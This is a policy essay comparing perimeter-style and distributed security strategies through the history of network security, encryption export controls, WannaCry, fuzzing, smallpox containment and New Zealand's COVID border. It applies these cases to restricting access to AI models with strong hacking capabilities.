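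Very low failure rates are hard to confirm. To be 95 percent confident that a set of safeguards fails less than 0.1 percent of the time, testers would need about 3,000 independent, realistic attempts to breach them, with no successes. An AI company can automate that many attacks on its filters and repeat them after every change, but a health agency can learn whether its safeguards work together only from occasional drills and real outbreaks.

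## What the history of computer security shows

Attackers have tested both strategies in computer security for decades. Companies have secured the perimeters of their networks, governments have restricted encryption and kept hacking tools secret, and programmers have given away software that finds security flaws. Both strategies have failed at times, and AI differs from each of these older technologies in some way that affects how the lessons apply.

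### From guarded networks to zero trust

In the 1990s most companies relied on a firewall, a device at the boundary between their own network and the internet that blocks unwanted traffic. Firewalls appealed partly because administrators found it easier to guard one boundary than to configure thousands of different machines safely, as *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) explains. Engineers knew from the start that the machines behind the boundary were poorly protected. In 1990 Bill Cheswick, who had set up such a gateway at the telephone company AT&T, described it as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre".

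By the early 2000s companies had to open many holes in their network perimeters to let in suppliers, partners and staff who worked elsewhere. Paul Simmonds, who ran security at several large firms, recalled that AstraZeneca had 137,000 active addresses inside its boundary and about 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. In 2003 Simmonds and other security chiefs, from firms including Royal Mail and BP, founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell down. They campaigned for "de-perimeterisation", meaning security that does not depend on the edge of a network.

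One of the Forum's models was a cash machine that sprays ink on its banknotes if a thief breaks it open. The ink makes the stolen notes worthless, so the bank can use a lighter machine and put it in more places. The Forum wanted to protect data in the same way, by giving each valuable item its own safeguards that would still work after an intruder had entered the network. Spencer and Pizio point out that this approach keeps perimeters but shrinks them to surround individual assets.

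Google came to the same view after a break-in. *A new approach to China* (Google, 2010) disclosed that attackers operating from China, detected in mid-December 2009, had stolen the company's intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later admitted in a speech that the company had built high walls but gave wide access to anyone who got past them. Google responded with BeyondCorp, a new design for its network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) describes how Google stopped treating its internal network as privileged and moved its corporate applications onto the internet. Employees could then work from any network, because access no longer depended on being in the office.

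In 2010 the analyst John Kindervag gave the approach the name that stuck, "zero trust". The Jericho Forum closed in 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that it had done its job. The usual reference today is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by NIST, the US standards agency. It sets out the principles, under which an organisation should assume that an attacker is already inside. It compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted and can move around the boarding area. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible.

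When an employee asks for a file, a program called the policy engine checks who is asking, whether the device has its latest security fixes, and whether the request fits the person's usual behaviour. If the engine approves, a second program opens a connection to that file alone. Each file needs its own approval, so a thief with a stolen password gets much less than the Google intruders did.

This history favours distributed defence, at least within an organisation, because the later checks still work after the first has failed. Central guards can still be useful. The policy engine is one, although Rose and colleagues list subversion of its decisions among the threats to the design. They also expect most organisations to keep a perimeter alongside the new checks.

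The change was also slow. In May 2021, about eighteen years after the Jericho Forum began, President Biden ordered US federal agencies to plan their move to zero trust. Defenders who expect attackers to have a new AI capability within months can't redesign their networks in that time, so they can only benefit from a redesign they have already begun.

Zero trust does less for an AI company than for a hospital. It limits how far an intruder can move through a network, which helps when the valuable data is spread over thousands of files. A thief who wants a model needs only its weights, and once a copy has left the network, its checks no longer apply. Weights that run only on chips the developer has approved would still offer some protection after a theft.

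AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are now exposing the limits of zero trust. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes the problem at Google, where an agent often inherits all of its user's permissions and acts far faster than any person could review. In the paper's example, an imaginary agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp allows this because the user, the agent and the machine all have valid credentials. The new design would also take into account that the user handles only financial services clients in the north-eastern United States and has recently been opening files unrelated to that work.

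If a request looks risky, the system can ask the person to touch a physical security key or get a manager's approval. Fixed rules set a minimum standard, and an AI system adds further checks. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early versions inside Google are detecting more abuse of access, but it gives no figures and says adoption elsewhere is only beginning.

### Controls on encryption

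For most of the Cold War, the US government treated encryption as a weapon because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Exporters of products that scrambled messages needed a licence for each customer, and officials could refuse one even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. This was a fortress strategy applied to mathematics, and Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

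The main export control in the 1990s was a limit on the length of encryption keys. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Under a 1992 deal, companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion such keys, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The US government's own standard for unclassified data used 56-bit keys, which would have taken the same computer more than 5,000 years.

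The controls were meant for foreign governments, but they also weakened encryption in the United States, leaving American businesses and individuals less protected. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making a separate, stronger version for domestic customers was expensive, and selling it showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone.

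The export rules also became harder to enforce. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the rules allowed for export. Federal prosecutors investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. In 1993 the government proposed a different kind of control, a stronger cipher called Clipper for which federal agencies would hold spare keys, but few people wanted it.

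The United States relaxed its encryption export controls over about four years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the Clinton administration allowed exports with 56-bit keys in 1996 if the manufacturer promised to build in a way to recover the keys, and dropped that condition in 1998. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

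Diffie and Landau give several reasons for this. The internet created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore, and foreign competitors were ready to meet it. Volunteers around the world were writing free software, so there was often no manufacturer to license. A federal appeals court had sided with Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who claimed a free-speech right to publish code, although it later withdrew the opinion. The armed forces wanted to buy commercial products with good security. Congress was close to voting on a bill that would have loosened the rules. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* notes that scholars have done little to establish how much each cause contributed to the end of the plan for spare keys.

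In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use the earlier controls on encryption as a warning against restricting AI, because encryption later made online shopping and banking possible. The harm people feared from encryption is harder to assess. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls but soon gave up. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures. Criminals and terrorists do use encryption, but governments have mostly decided that everyone else's need for it matters more.

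The old export controls kept causing damage after they ended. Software written in the 1990s had to support weak "export-grade" keys, and much of it still did in 2015, when researchers found that an attacker could trick a browser and a website into using them. This flaw, called FREAK, initially affected 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack*. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the protocol. A related flaw, Logjam, affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites, according to TechRadar's *HTTPS exploit ready to terrorise thousands of websites and mail servers*.

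The comparison with encryption is weakest on harm. Encryption mainly protects its users, and when it spread, the government lost some of its ability to monitor communications. A model that writes exploits protects people only if someone uses it to repair software, and attackers can use it to do direct damage in the meantime. Encryption was also much harder to contain, because a programmer could write a strong cipher alone and print it in a book, while training a frontier model still takes many chips.

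The controls on encryption mainly hindered law-abiding companies and customers who bought ordinary products, while determined users could get strong encryption anyway. Restrictions on AI could have the same effect if they stay in place after attackers have an alternative. The FREAK episode is a reason to write an end date into such restrictions.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) also took a fortress approach to the software flaws and exploits it collected for spying, keeping them secret. One exploit, EternalBlue, attacked Microsoft Windows' file-sharing system and could take over a computer across a network without its user clicking on anything. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, and did so only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit.

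| Date in 2017 | What happened | Days after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues a fix for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry starts to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya starts to spread | 105 |

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. EternalBlue let it copy itself from one unpatched machine to the next. Europol, the European police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries within days. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

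Britain's National Health Service was among the worst affected. The National Audit Office, which checks the British government's spending, found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts, and that the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health department put the cost at £92 million. It could have been much higher, but on the first day Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed an unregistered web address in the program's code and registered it, which turned out to stop most copies of WannaCry.

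NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, did more damage. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread with EternalBlue, but it also collected passwords from the machines it infected. With an administrator's password, it could spread to computers that had installed Microsoft's fix. Defences inside many victims' networks were again weak, because those networks accepted any valid password. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the shipping company Maersk lost nearly every copy of the directory that controlled its network. It rebuilt from a copy in Ghana that survived because a power cut happened to take it offline before the attack.

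Both strategies did badly in this case. The NSA has more money and expertise for guarding secrets than any AI company, and it still lost the exploit. Nobody has publicly established how. The fortress strategy also did harm before the exploit was lost, because the agency could keep using the flaw only while Microsoft left it unrepaired. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, Microsoft would have had five years to distribute a fix. In 2012 Microsoft also still supported Windows XP, which many hospitals kept using long after regular updates ended in 2014.

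Distributed defence failed more simply, because organisations had not installed a free fix that was already available. England's health service had received warnings to install it. The security company Kaspersky found about 98 percent of the infected machines it could identify ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had issued the fix in March, so old versions of Windows were not the main problem. Empirical Security more recently measured how quickly organisations repair flaws, and found that on average they halve what remains every 159 days. At that pace, about 77 percent of vulnerable machines would still have been exposed when WannaCry began. The real figure was probably lower because Microsoft had labelled the fix critical, but enough machines were still exposed for WannaCry to spread.

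The two strategies helped a little in combination. The NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to issue a fix a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in 2017, and every organisation that installed the fix promptly was safe from WannaCry. But the warning was an emergency measure after a theft, and too few people knew why the update was urgent. Staged access to AI models is a planned way to give defenders the same kind of head start.

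A leaked model that finds flaws would be worse than a leaked exploit in one important way, because it can look for another flaw after the first is fixed. EternalBlue stopped working on each machine as soon as its owner installed the fix. However, a thief needs far longer to copy a model's weights than to copy a tiny exploit. An AI company that finds a flaw also usually has no reason to hide it from the software's maker, whereas an intelligence agency loses a weapon when it reports one.

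### Bug-finding tools that anyone can use

Programmers took the opposite approach with tools that search for flaws automatically. The best known are fuzzers, which feed a program random or malformed input and record what makes it crash. In the first major study, published in 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin crashed between a quarter and a third of the standard utility programs on every version of the Unix operating system they tested. Later tools also use symbolic execution, which analyses a program mathematically to work out which inputs would reach each part of it.

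Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize that these tools have been "superhuman" for years. A fuzzer can try more inputs in a day than a person could in a lifetime. Anyone can download one, including criminals, but companies and researchers who wanted to fix software paid for much of the tools' development and became their main users. Defenders had an advantage because a company can run a fuzzer on its own source code, while an outsider often has only the finished program. The company can also test each new version before releasing it.

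Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers continuously on important open-source programs since 2016, free of charge. By May 2025 it had helped maintainers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. Keeping fuzzers secret would have denied them to most of those maintainers, who are often volunteers, while skilled attackers could have written their own.

Bug bounties are a similar form of openness, in which a company promises to pay outsiders who report flaws privately. The browser maker Netscape offered one in 1995. When the US Defense Department tried this in 2016, more than 1,400 people took part and reported 138 genuine flaws, at a total cost of about $150,000. A bounty works only on people who would rather report a flaw than sell it, and selling can pay well. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits and resold them to governments, offered up to $2.5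 million for a way to take over an Android phone.

Kapoor and Narayanan recall that before these defences matured, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They concede that government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the harm. Society got through this period without restricting access to computers or the internet, but the damage was mostly lost business, which companies could recover from.

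Fuzzers are the most encouraging precedent for open access to AI, but it depends on attackers needing expertise, and AI is reducing that need. A fuzzer produces a list of crashes, and an expert then has to work out which ones an attacker could use and write the exploit. Most people with that expertise had legitimate jobs, so fuzzers helped defenders more. Claude Mythos Preview can do all of this for a novice, so an equivalent open model would help people who lacked the expertise to benefit from fuzzers. Unlike a fuzzer, it could also write the patch. Whether it would help attackers or defenders more depends on whether defenders install patches faster than attackers use exploits, and WannaCry suggests that organisations that update by hand may be too slow.

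AI has already improved the older tools. In 2024 Google used a language model to write new test programs for OSS-Fuzz and found a flaw that had probably been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for two decades. People had already fuzzed OpenSSL for a vast number of hours without reaching the flawed code.

### One flaw in thousands of organisations

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, had caused a much larger alarm in 2014. Websites use OpenSSL to encrypt their connections, and a browser could send it a short message labelled as much longer. OpenSSL would reply with the message plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, which could include passwords or the site's secret keys. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that the flaw affected about half a million websites, or 17 percent of those with certificates that browsers accepted.

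Those websites belonged to separate organisations with separate security teams, but for this purpose they shared a single safeguard, OpenSSL. In this kind of common-cause failure, adding more defenders adds no protection. OpenSSL was also badly underfunded, with one full-time developer and typically about $2,000 a year in donations. Some of the world's richest companies relied on it, but each could leave the others to fund it.

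A year later the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a free fuzzer could find Heartbleed in about six hours. Giving everyone a good tool had not ensured that anyone would use it on the right program. OSS-Fuzz, which made someone responsible for checking shared software, was partly a response to this failure.

Organisations can also depend on a shared component without knowing it. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free program that other software uses to keep records of events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. In *Minecraft*, typing that line into the game's chat was enough. Many organisations did not know whether they had Log4j, because it came inside products they had bought. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain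 in use for a decade or longer.

Sharing does let one repair reach every user, which is the advantage Project Glasswing relies on. After researchers disclosed FREAK, the share of trusted secure servers at risk fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent, according to Censys. Following the usual advice to use more varied software would lose some of this benefit, and small organisations could not afford to maintain their own encryption library anyway. It makes more sense for them to keep sharing components and for governments and large companies to pay for the upkeep.

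Defenders who adopt AI may create a new shared weakness. If most software makers check their code with the same two or three models, any type of flaw those models overlook will remain in all their products. An attacker with a different model might find it. This is an argument for giving defenders several independent models, whether their weights are open or closed.

### What carries over to AI

The strongest lesson is to plan for defences to fail. Google's network perimeter, the NSA's secrecy and the export rules each worked for a time, and the damage after they failed depended on what people had done in the meantime. AI companies should guard their model weights, but a government that treats this as a substitute for repairing hospital networks is repeating the mistake that preceded the WannaCry attack of 2017.

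Security also depends on who has to act. OSS-Fuzz works well because a few maintainers can fix a flaw at its source. WannaCry spread because thousands of organisations each had to install an update, and many were short of staff or afraid of disrupting old equipment. Automatic updates shift that work from the organisations to the maintainers. Owners of equipment that cannot update itself need to limit what an intruder can reach, and zero trust is the best-developed method for doing this.

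The case for openness is strong for tools that mostly help the people maintaining a system, such as encryption and fuzzers, but weaker for a model that lets a novice turn a flaw into a working attack. Restricting such a model for a short time is consistent with this history if defenders receive the model's findings early and the restriction ends when attackers have an equivalent.

None of this transfers easily to biological weapons, because no company can fix weaknesses in the human body the way Microsoft could send the same software fix to every country in a day.

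## What the history of disease control shows

Health workers eradicated smallpox, which killed about a third of those who caught it, even though they had to protect people one at a time. Governments then confined the remaining virus to two laboratories. Smallpox allows an unusually direct comparison of the two strategies, because people first used distributed defence against the virus and then a fortress to contain what was left.

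### Finding every case

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Thousands of local health workers did most of the work. According to *Smallpox Eradication*, an exhibit by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), American advisers provided training and transport, but each country ran its own campaign.

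The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate almost everyone. A WHO committee called for 100 percent coverage in 1964 because its members assumed that such a contagious disease would spread to any group left unvaccinated. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) describes how field workers found a method that needed less vaccine. In early 1967 William Foege, who led the work in eastern Nigeria, faced an epidemic before his first shipments of vaccine had arrived. He asked friends and missionaries to give the little vaccine they had to people who had been close to a patient, and the outbreak soon ended.

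This became known as ring vaccination. Workers isolated each patient, vaccinated the patient's contacts and watched them for early symptoms. They then vaccinated the contacts of those contacts, often a whole village, in case they had missed someone in the first ring. After eastern Nigeria switched to this method, it stopped transmission in five months with only 750,000 of its 12 million people vaccinated. More people than that were immune, since smallpox survivors rarely catch it again.

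Ring vaccination only works if someone finds the cases, and official reports in Nigeria captured about 5 percent of them. Teams therefore took photographs of smallpox patients to markets and schools and asked whether anyone had seen a similar illness. India paid a reward for reporting a case and raised it from 25 to 100 rupees as cases became rare. Many West African families hid sick relatives because they had learned that few people returned from the smallpox hospitals. Workers got more cooperation when they let patients stay at home and vaccinated whoever was nursing them. A company that expects punishment for reporting a cyberattack has a similar reason to hide it.

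Smallpox was also unusually easy to contain. Its rash was distinctive, and patients did not infect others in the first few days of illness. It spread mostly through prolonged face-to-face contact, and vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease. Travellers brought smallpox into Europe 47 times between 1950 and 1971, and on 13 of those occasions nobody else caught it.

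In 2002 Edward Kaplan and colleagues modelled a smallpox attack and found that mass vaccination would work better than ring vaccination. Lane, who once ran the CDC's smallpox programme, objects that they assumed workers would find only half of all contacts and that patients would be infectious before they had symptoms. Those assumptions may be wrong for smallpox, but people with COVID-19 can infect others before they have symptoms. Intruders can similarly stay hidden in a computer network for months, so defenders cannot count on tracing every attack in time.

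### How many people can go unprotected

Vaccination also protects people who have not had it. A population has herd immunity when so many people are immune that an outbreak dies out before it reaches everyone else. The number needed depends on R0, the average number of people a patient infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each patient infects an average of R0 × (1 − p) people. The outbreak shrinks if this is less than one, which means that

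p > 1 − 1/R0

For a disease with an R0 of 5, which is within the usual range of estimates for smallpox, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent. Origins, a history magazine from Ohio State University, reports that the campaign aimed to vaccinate more than 80 percent of people in affected countries and then used ring vaccination to deal with the remaining cases.

Suppose 85 percent of people are immune. Each patient then infects 0.75 others on average, and one imported case leads to an average of four cases, including the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4). The virus reaches very few of the unprotected 15 percent, because most of the people it would have to pass through are immune. Secrecy cannot tolerate similar gaps, because one leak ends it however careful the other holders are.

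The formula assumes that people mix at random, that vaccination protects fully and permanently, and that R0 stays the same. Real vaccines fail in some people. If a vaccine works in 90 percent of recipients, a country that needs 80 percent immunity has to vaccinate about 89 percent of its people. R0 also changes with the season, people's behaviour and the virus itself.

Random mixing is often the least realistic assumption. In the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, a careful survey found that 88 percent of people had been successfully vaccinated, yet an outbreak soon afterwards caused 33 cases. With an R0 of 5 and random mixing, one imported case should have led to an average of 2.5 cases. Most of the patients belonged to a religious group that refused vaccination, and its members spent much of their time together. Average coverage can be just as misleading in computer security if most of the unpatched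 machines are in the same few hospitals.

Herd immunity also requires harm to pass from one victim to the next. The WannaCry ransomware spread this way, so each patched computer gave some protection to the computers around it. But a criminal who attacks hospitals one by one over the internet can reach each of them directly. If 15 percent of the hospitals have not installed a patch, the criminal can try every one of those.

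### From 75 laboratories to two

Once smallpox had stopped spreading naturally, laboratories were the main remaining source of the virus, and in 1976 nobody knew how many of them had it. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the WHO's history of the campaign, describes how officials wrote to governments and to 823 virus laboratories, and searched scientific journals for researchers who had worked with the virus. They found 75 laboratories that held it. The true number was higher, because several virologists who had said in good faith that they had none later found some.

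Many of these laboratories had kept the virus to compare with samples from suspected patients. They took few precautions because vaccination protected their staff. In 1954, two researchers put a patient's scabs in an envelope in a laboratory cupboard and tested one each year to see how long the virus survived.

The number of laboratories holding smallpox virus fell to 18 by the end of 1977 and to two by the end of 1983. One was at the CDC in Atlanta and the other was in Moscow. Russia later moved its stock to Vector, a research centre in Siberia. Building this fortress took eight years, even though most governments supported it and few laboratories still needed the virus. AI companies have much stronger reasons to keep their models than those laboratories had to keep the virus.

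One of the laboratories that still held its stock was at the University of Birmingham in England. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above it, fell ill with smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, and died the following month. The official inquiry, led by the bacteriologist Shooter, had "no doubt" that the virus came from the laboratory but could not establish how it had reached her (Shooter, 1980, *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*). It might have travelled through a service duct or a corridor, or on a colleague's hands or clothes. The university disputed much of the report, and a court later dismissed a case against the university.

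The British health department inspected the laboratory's safety in 1976 and approved it. The department did not inspect it again, although the staff, facilities and work changed considerably over the next two years. WHO inspectors visited in May 1978 and had "considerable reservations", but the WHO let the work continue and did not tell the British government about the problems. Shooter thought this was partly because the laboratory's research was important to the WHO's own eradication campaign, and partly because the laboratory planned to stop working with smallpox at the end of the year. Three weeks after the WHO inspection, the laboratory received another 22 strains of the virus. A government that depends on an AI company's models for its own security work could find it similarly hard to enforce safety rules against that company.

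Distributed defence stopped the outbreak. Local health workers traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's close contacts, and only one other person caught the disease. This was Parker's mother, who had been vaccinated on the day her daughter was diagnosed and had a mild case.

A similar leak today could be much more dangerous, because countries stopped routine vaccination after eradication and few younger people are immune. In 1969 WHO consultants thought a large smallpox attack was unlikely against countries that vaccinated regularly. Eradication led to the loss of this protection and made the security of the two laboratories more important. The United States keeps enough vaccine for its general population, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), but health workers would still have to deliver it in time.

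### Knowing that the fortress is complete

In July 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist who was preparing to move out of a shared cold room near Washington found 12 unclaimed cardboard boxes at the back. They held 327 vials of biological material, six of them labelled as smallpox virus (FDA, 2016). Tests confirmed that the vials contained smallpox DNA, and some of the virus was still alive, according to the headline of Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*.

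According to their labels, the vials dated from about 1946 to 1964, but the building was built in 1968, so someone must have moved them there. No single person was responsible for the room. The FDA had not made a complete inventory when the world consolidated its smallpox stocks around 1980, or in 2003, when the US government introduced a programme to control dangerous pathogens. The vials apparently harmed nobody, and in 2015 the CDC destroyed the six labelled as smallpox while WHO officials watched. But for three decades governments had wrongly believed that only two laboratories held the virus.

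*Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the WHO's history of the campaign, had warned that stocks of the virus could be forgotten, because laboratories rarely empty their freezers and the people who remembered working with smallpox would leave. Forgotten stocks had already turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. In northern China, traditional practitioners kept live smallpox material in sealed jars with honey and infected people with small amounts to protect them. This set off outbreaks in the 1960s, the first about six years after the last reported cases in the area. The WHO did not hear of these outbreaks until 1984.

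Inspectors can check only the stocks they know about. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists visits to both authorised laboratories, including one to Vector in November 2025. The WHO (2026) team that visited Atlanta this spring found nothing that needed immediate correction. These inspections are good evidence about the security of the two laboratories, but they cannot rule out another forgotten box elsewhere.

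AI companies have one advantage over laboratories that store frozen vials, because their computers can record every authorised copy of a model's weights. But weights are harder to keep track of than vials, since a backup system may make new copies every night. A company would have to search old backups and test machines, as well as the servers it guards, to find all its copies, and a stolen copy would not appear in any inventory.

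Finding and destroying every vial of smallpox virus would no longer eliminate the threat. The National Academies conclude that scientists could now recreate the virus from its genome, which has been public for decades. Confining the stocks still makes an attack harder, because making a virus from scratch takes far more skill than stealing a vial. No known attack has used smallpox since eradication, though nobody can say how much of this is due to the fortress strategy.

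The fortress has also lasted longer than planned. In 1996 the WHO recommended destroying all remaining stocks of the virus by June 1999, but both laboratories still have them. The National Academies think some research with the live virus is still essential for developing better tests, vaccines and treatments. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep the virus, and each laboratory that keeps it must trust its own staff.

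### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a large mail centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years. Far more people could have died if anthrax spread easily between people, as smallpox does.

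The FBI and postal inspectors investigated for seven years. For part of that time they suspected a scientist whom they later ruled out. They traced the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, and concluded that he had acted alone. The case also relied on evidence about his working hours, emails and behaviour. The Department of Justice suggested that he feared his life's work was about to fail. Ivins took his own life in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

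Scientists have questioned part of the evidence. The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its laboratory methods. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. If the spores did come from the flask, someone had grown more of them before filling the envelopes. The reviewers could not tell how much skill this had required, and estimated that it took anywhere from two or three days to several months. They did not assess the rest of the police evidence and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

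An insider remains the most likely source even if the FBI blamed the wrong person. Both reports agree that the letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and later shared with laboratories around the world. The Department of Justice says nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. The sender therefore very probably had access to a laboratory's stock, or got the spores from someone who did.

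Locking a laboratory gives little protection against the people authorised to work in it. The army laboratory had good reason to hold anthrax, because its staff were working on vaccines and other defences. After 2001 the US government greatly expanded research on defences against biological attack, which gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. An AI company also has to give some employees access to its most dangerous models so that they can test and improve the safeguards. It cannot keep everyone out, but it can require two people for each sensitive action and watch for unusual behaviour.

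### New Zealand's closed border

New Zealand used a different kind of fortress, one it intended to be temporary. On 19 March 2020 it closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and permanent residents, who soon had to spend two weeks in guarded hotels on arrival. A strict national lockdown then ended the spread of COVID-19 inside the country. For most of the next year and a half, New Zealanders could go to work, school and concerts while the virus killed millions of people elsewhere.

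| Date | What had happened | Share of population fully vaccinated | COVID-19 deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2020 | Border closes | None | 0 |
| 17 August 2021 | Delta variant found in Auckland | About 19% | 26 |
| End of 2021 | Delta still spreading at a low level | About 75% | About 50 |
| End of 2022 | Border fully open since July; Omicron widespread | About 80% | More than 2,000 |

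By the end of 2021, about 10 people per million had died of COVID-19 in New Zealand, compared with about 2,500 per million in the United States. Most of New Zealand's deaths came later, after the more contagious Omicron variant arrived and the government reopened the border in stages. But by then most people had some protection against severe illness, and even at the end of 2022 the death rate was less than a fifth of the American one. Geography helped as well as the border closure, since New Zealand is a remote island country with few points of entry.

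The virus also got through the border several times, and officials had a second line of defence ready. An outbreak in Auckland in August 2020 infected 179 people before testing, contact tracing and a local lockdown ended it. A year later, the Delta variant spread from a traveller in quarantine, and the same methods slowed the outbreak but could not stop it. An AI company whose model weights leak has no equivalent of a lockdown, because it cannot find and isolate everyone who has a copy.

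New Zealand was slow to use the time it had gained. Vaccination began in February 2021, but by mid-August fewer than one in five people had received two doses. This was largely because vaccine deliveries were limited, but people may also have felt little urgency while there was no virus around them. After Delta arrived, the share rose to about three in four in less than five months. AI developers who want defenders to use an adaptation buffer well should therefore set deadlines for repairs, and not rely on people being motivated by a threat they cannot yet see.

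The strategy also did considerable harm. Tourism had brought in about a fifth of the country's export earnings, and overseas visitors fell from almost 3.9 million in 2019 to about 200,000 in 2021. Employers ran short of foreign workers. There were too few quarantine places for all the citizens who wanted to come home, and the government allocated many of the places by a kind of lottery. In 2022 the High Court ruled that for part of late 2021 this system had unjustifiably limited citizens' right to enter their own country. Auckland's last lockdown, after Delta got through the border, lasted 107 days.

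New Zealanders accepted these hardships partly because they knew a vaccine would make the closure unnecessary. Officials could measure progress by counting doses. Restrictions on AI models are easier to justify if they come with a target, such as the share of hospitals that have repaired a particular set of flaws. Without a target, a government may find it hard to decide when to lift the restrictions.

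### Attackers are not viruses

The record of natural outbreaks probably makes a given level of protection look better than it would be against a deliberate attack, because human attackers can study defences and viruses cannot. Viruses evolve through random mutation and natural selection, and Omicron infected many vaccinated people. A human attacker can look for the one hospital that has not installed a software fix, strike on a public holiday when few staff are at work, and rehearse on a copy of the hospital's software. Deliberate biological attacks could also be harder to stop than natural outbreaks. The National Academies warn that deliberate changes to the smallpox genome could affect how easily the virus spreads and how severe it is, and that misuse of new biotechnology could make an established vaccine or drug ineffective.

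Software also spreads much faster than disease. A smallpox patient usually fell ill 10 to 12 days after infection, which gave health workers time to find and vaccinate the patient's contacts. An attacker can send a working exploit to thousands of machines within minutes, and a criminal group can share it with others just as quickly.

Defenders gain from the same speed. A software company can send a fix to every customer within hours, while health workers in the intensified smallpox campaign spent a decade carrying vaccine to remote villages and pricking each person's skin with a needle. Fixes take longer to reach old hospital equipment that someone has to repair by hand. A software fix also usually closes only one flaw, whereas a single successful smallpox vaccination protected a person against every natural strain of the virus for years.

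## How long restricted AI capabilities stay restricted

Recently, when a company has restricted an AI model with strong hacking skills, another company has published the weights of a comparable model about four to seven months later. By comparison, New Zealand's closed border gave the country about seventeen months before the Delta variant of COVID-19 got through.

### Measuring the lag

The most detailed measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. Its researchers take a new open-weight model, find a leading closed model that did about as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. In July 2026 they published results for two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

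The models first attempted 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest call for more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

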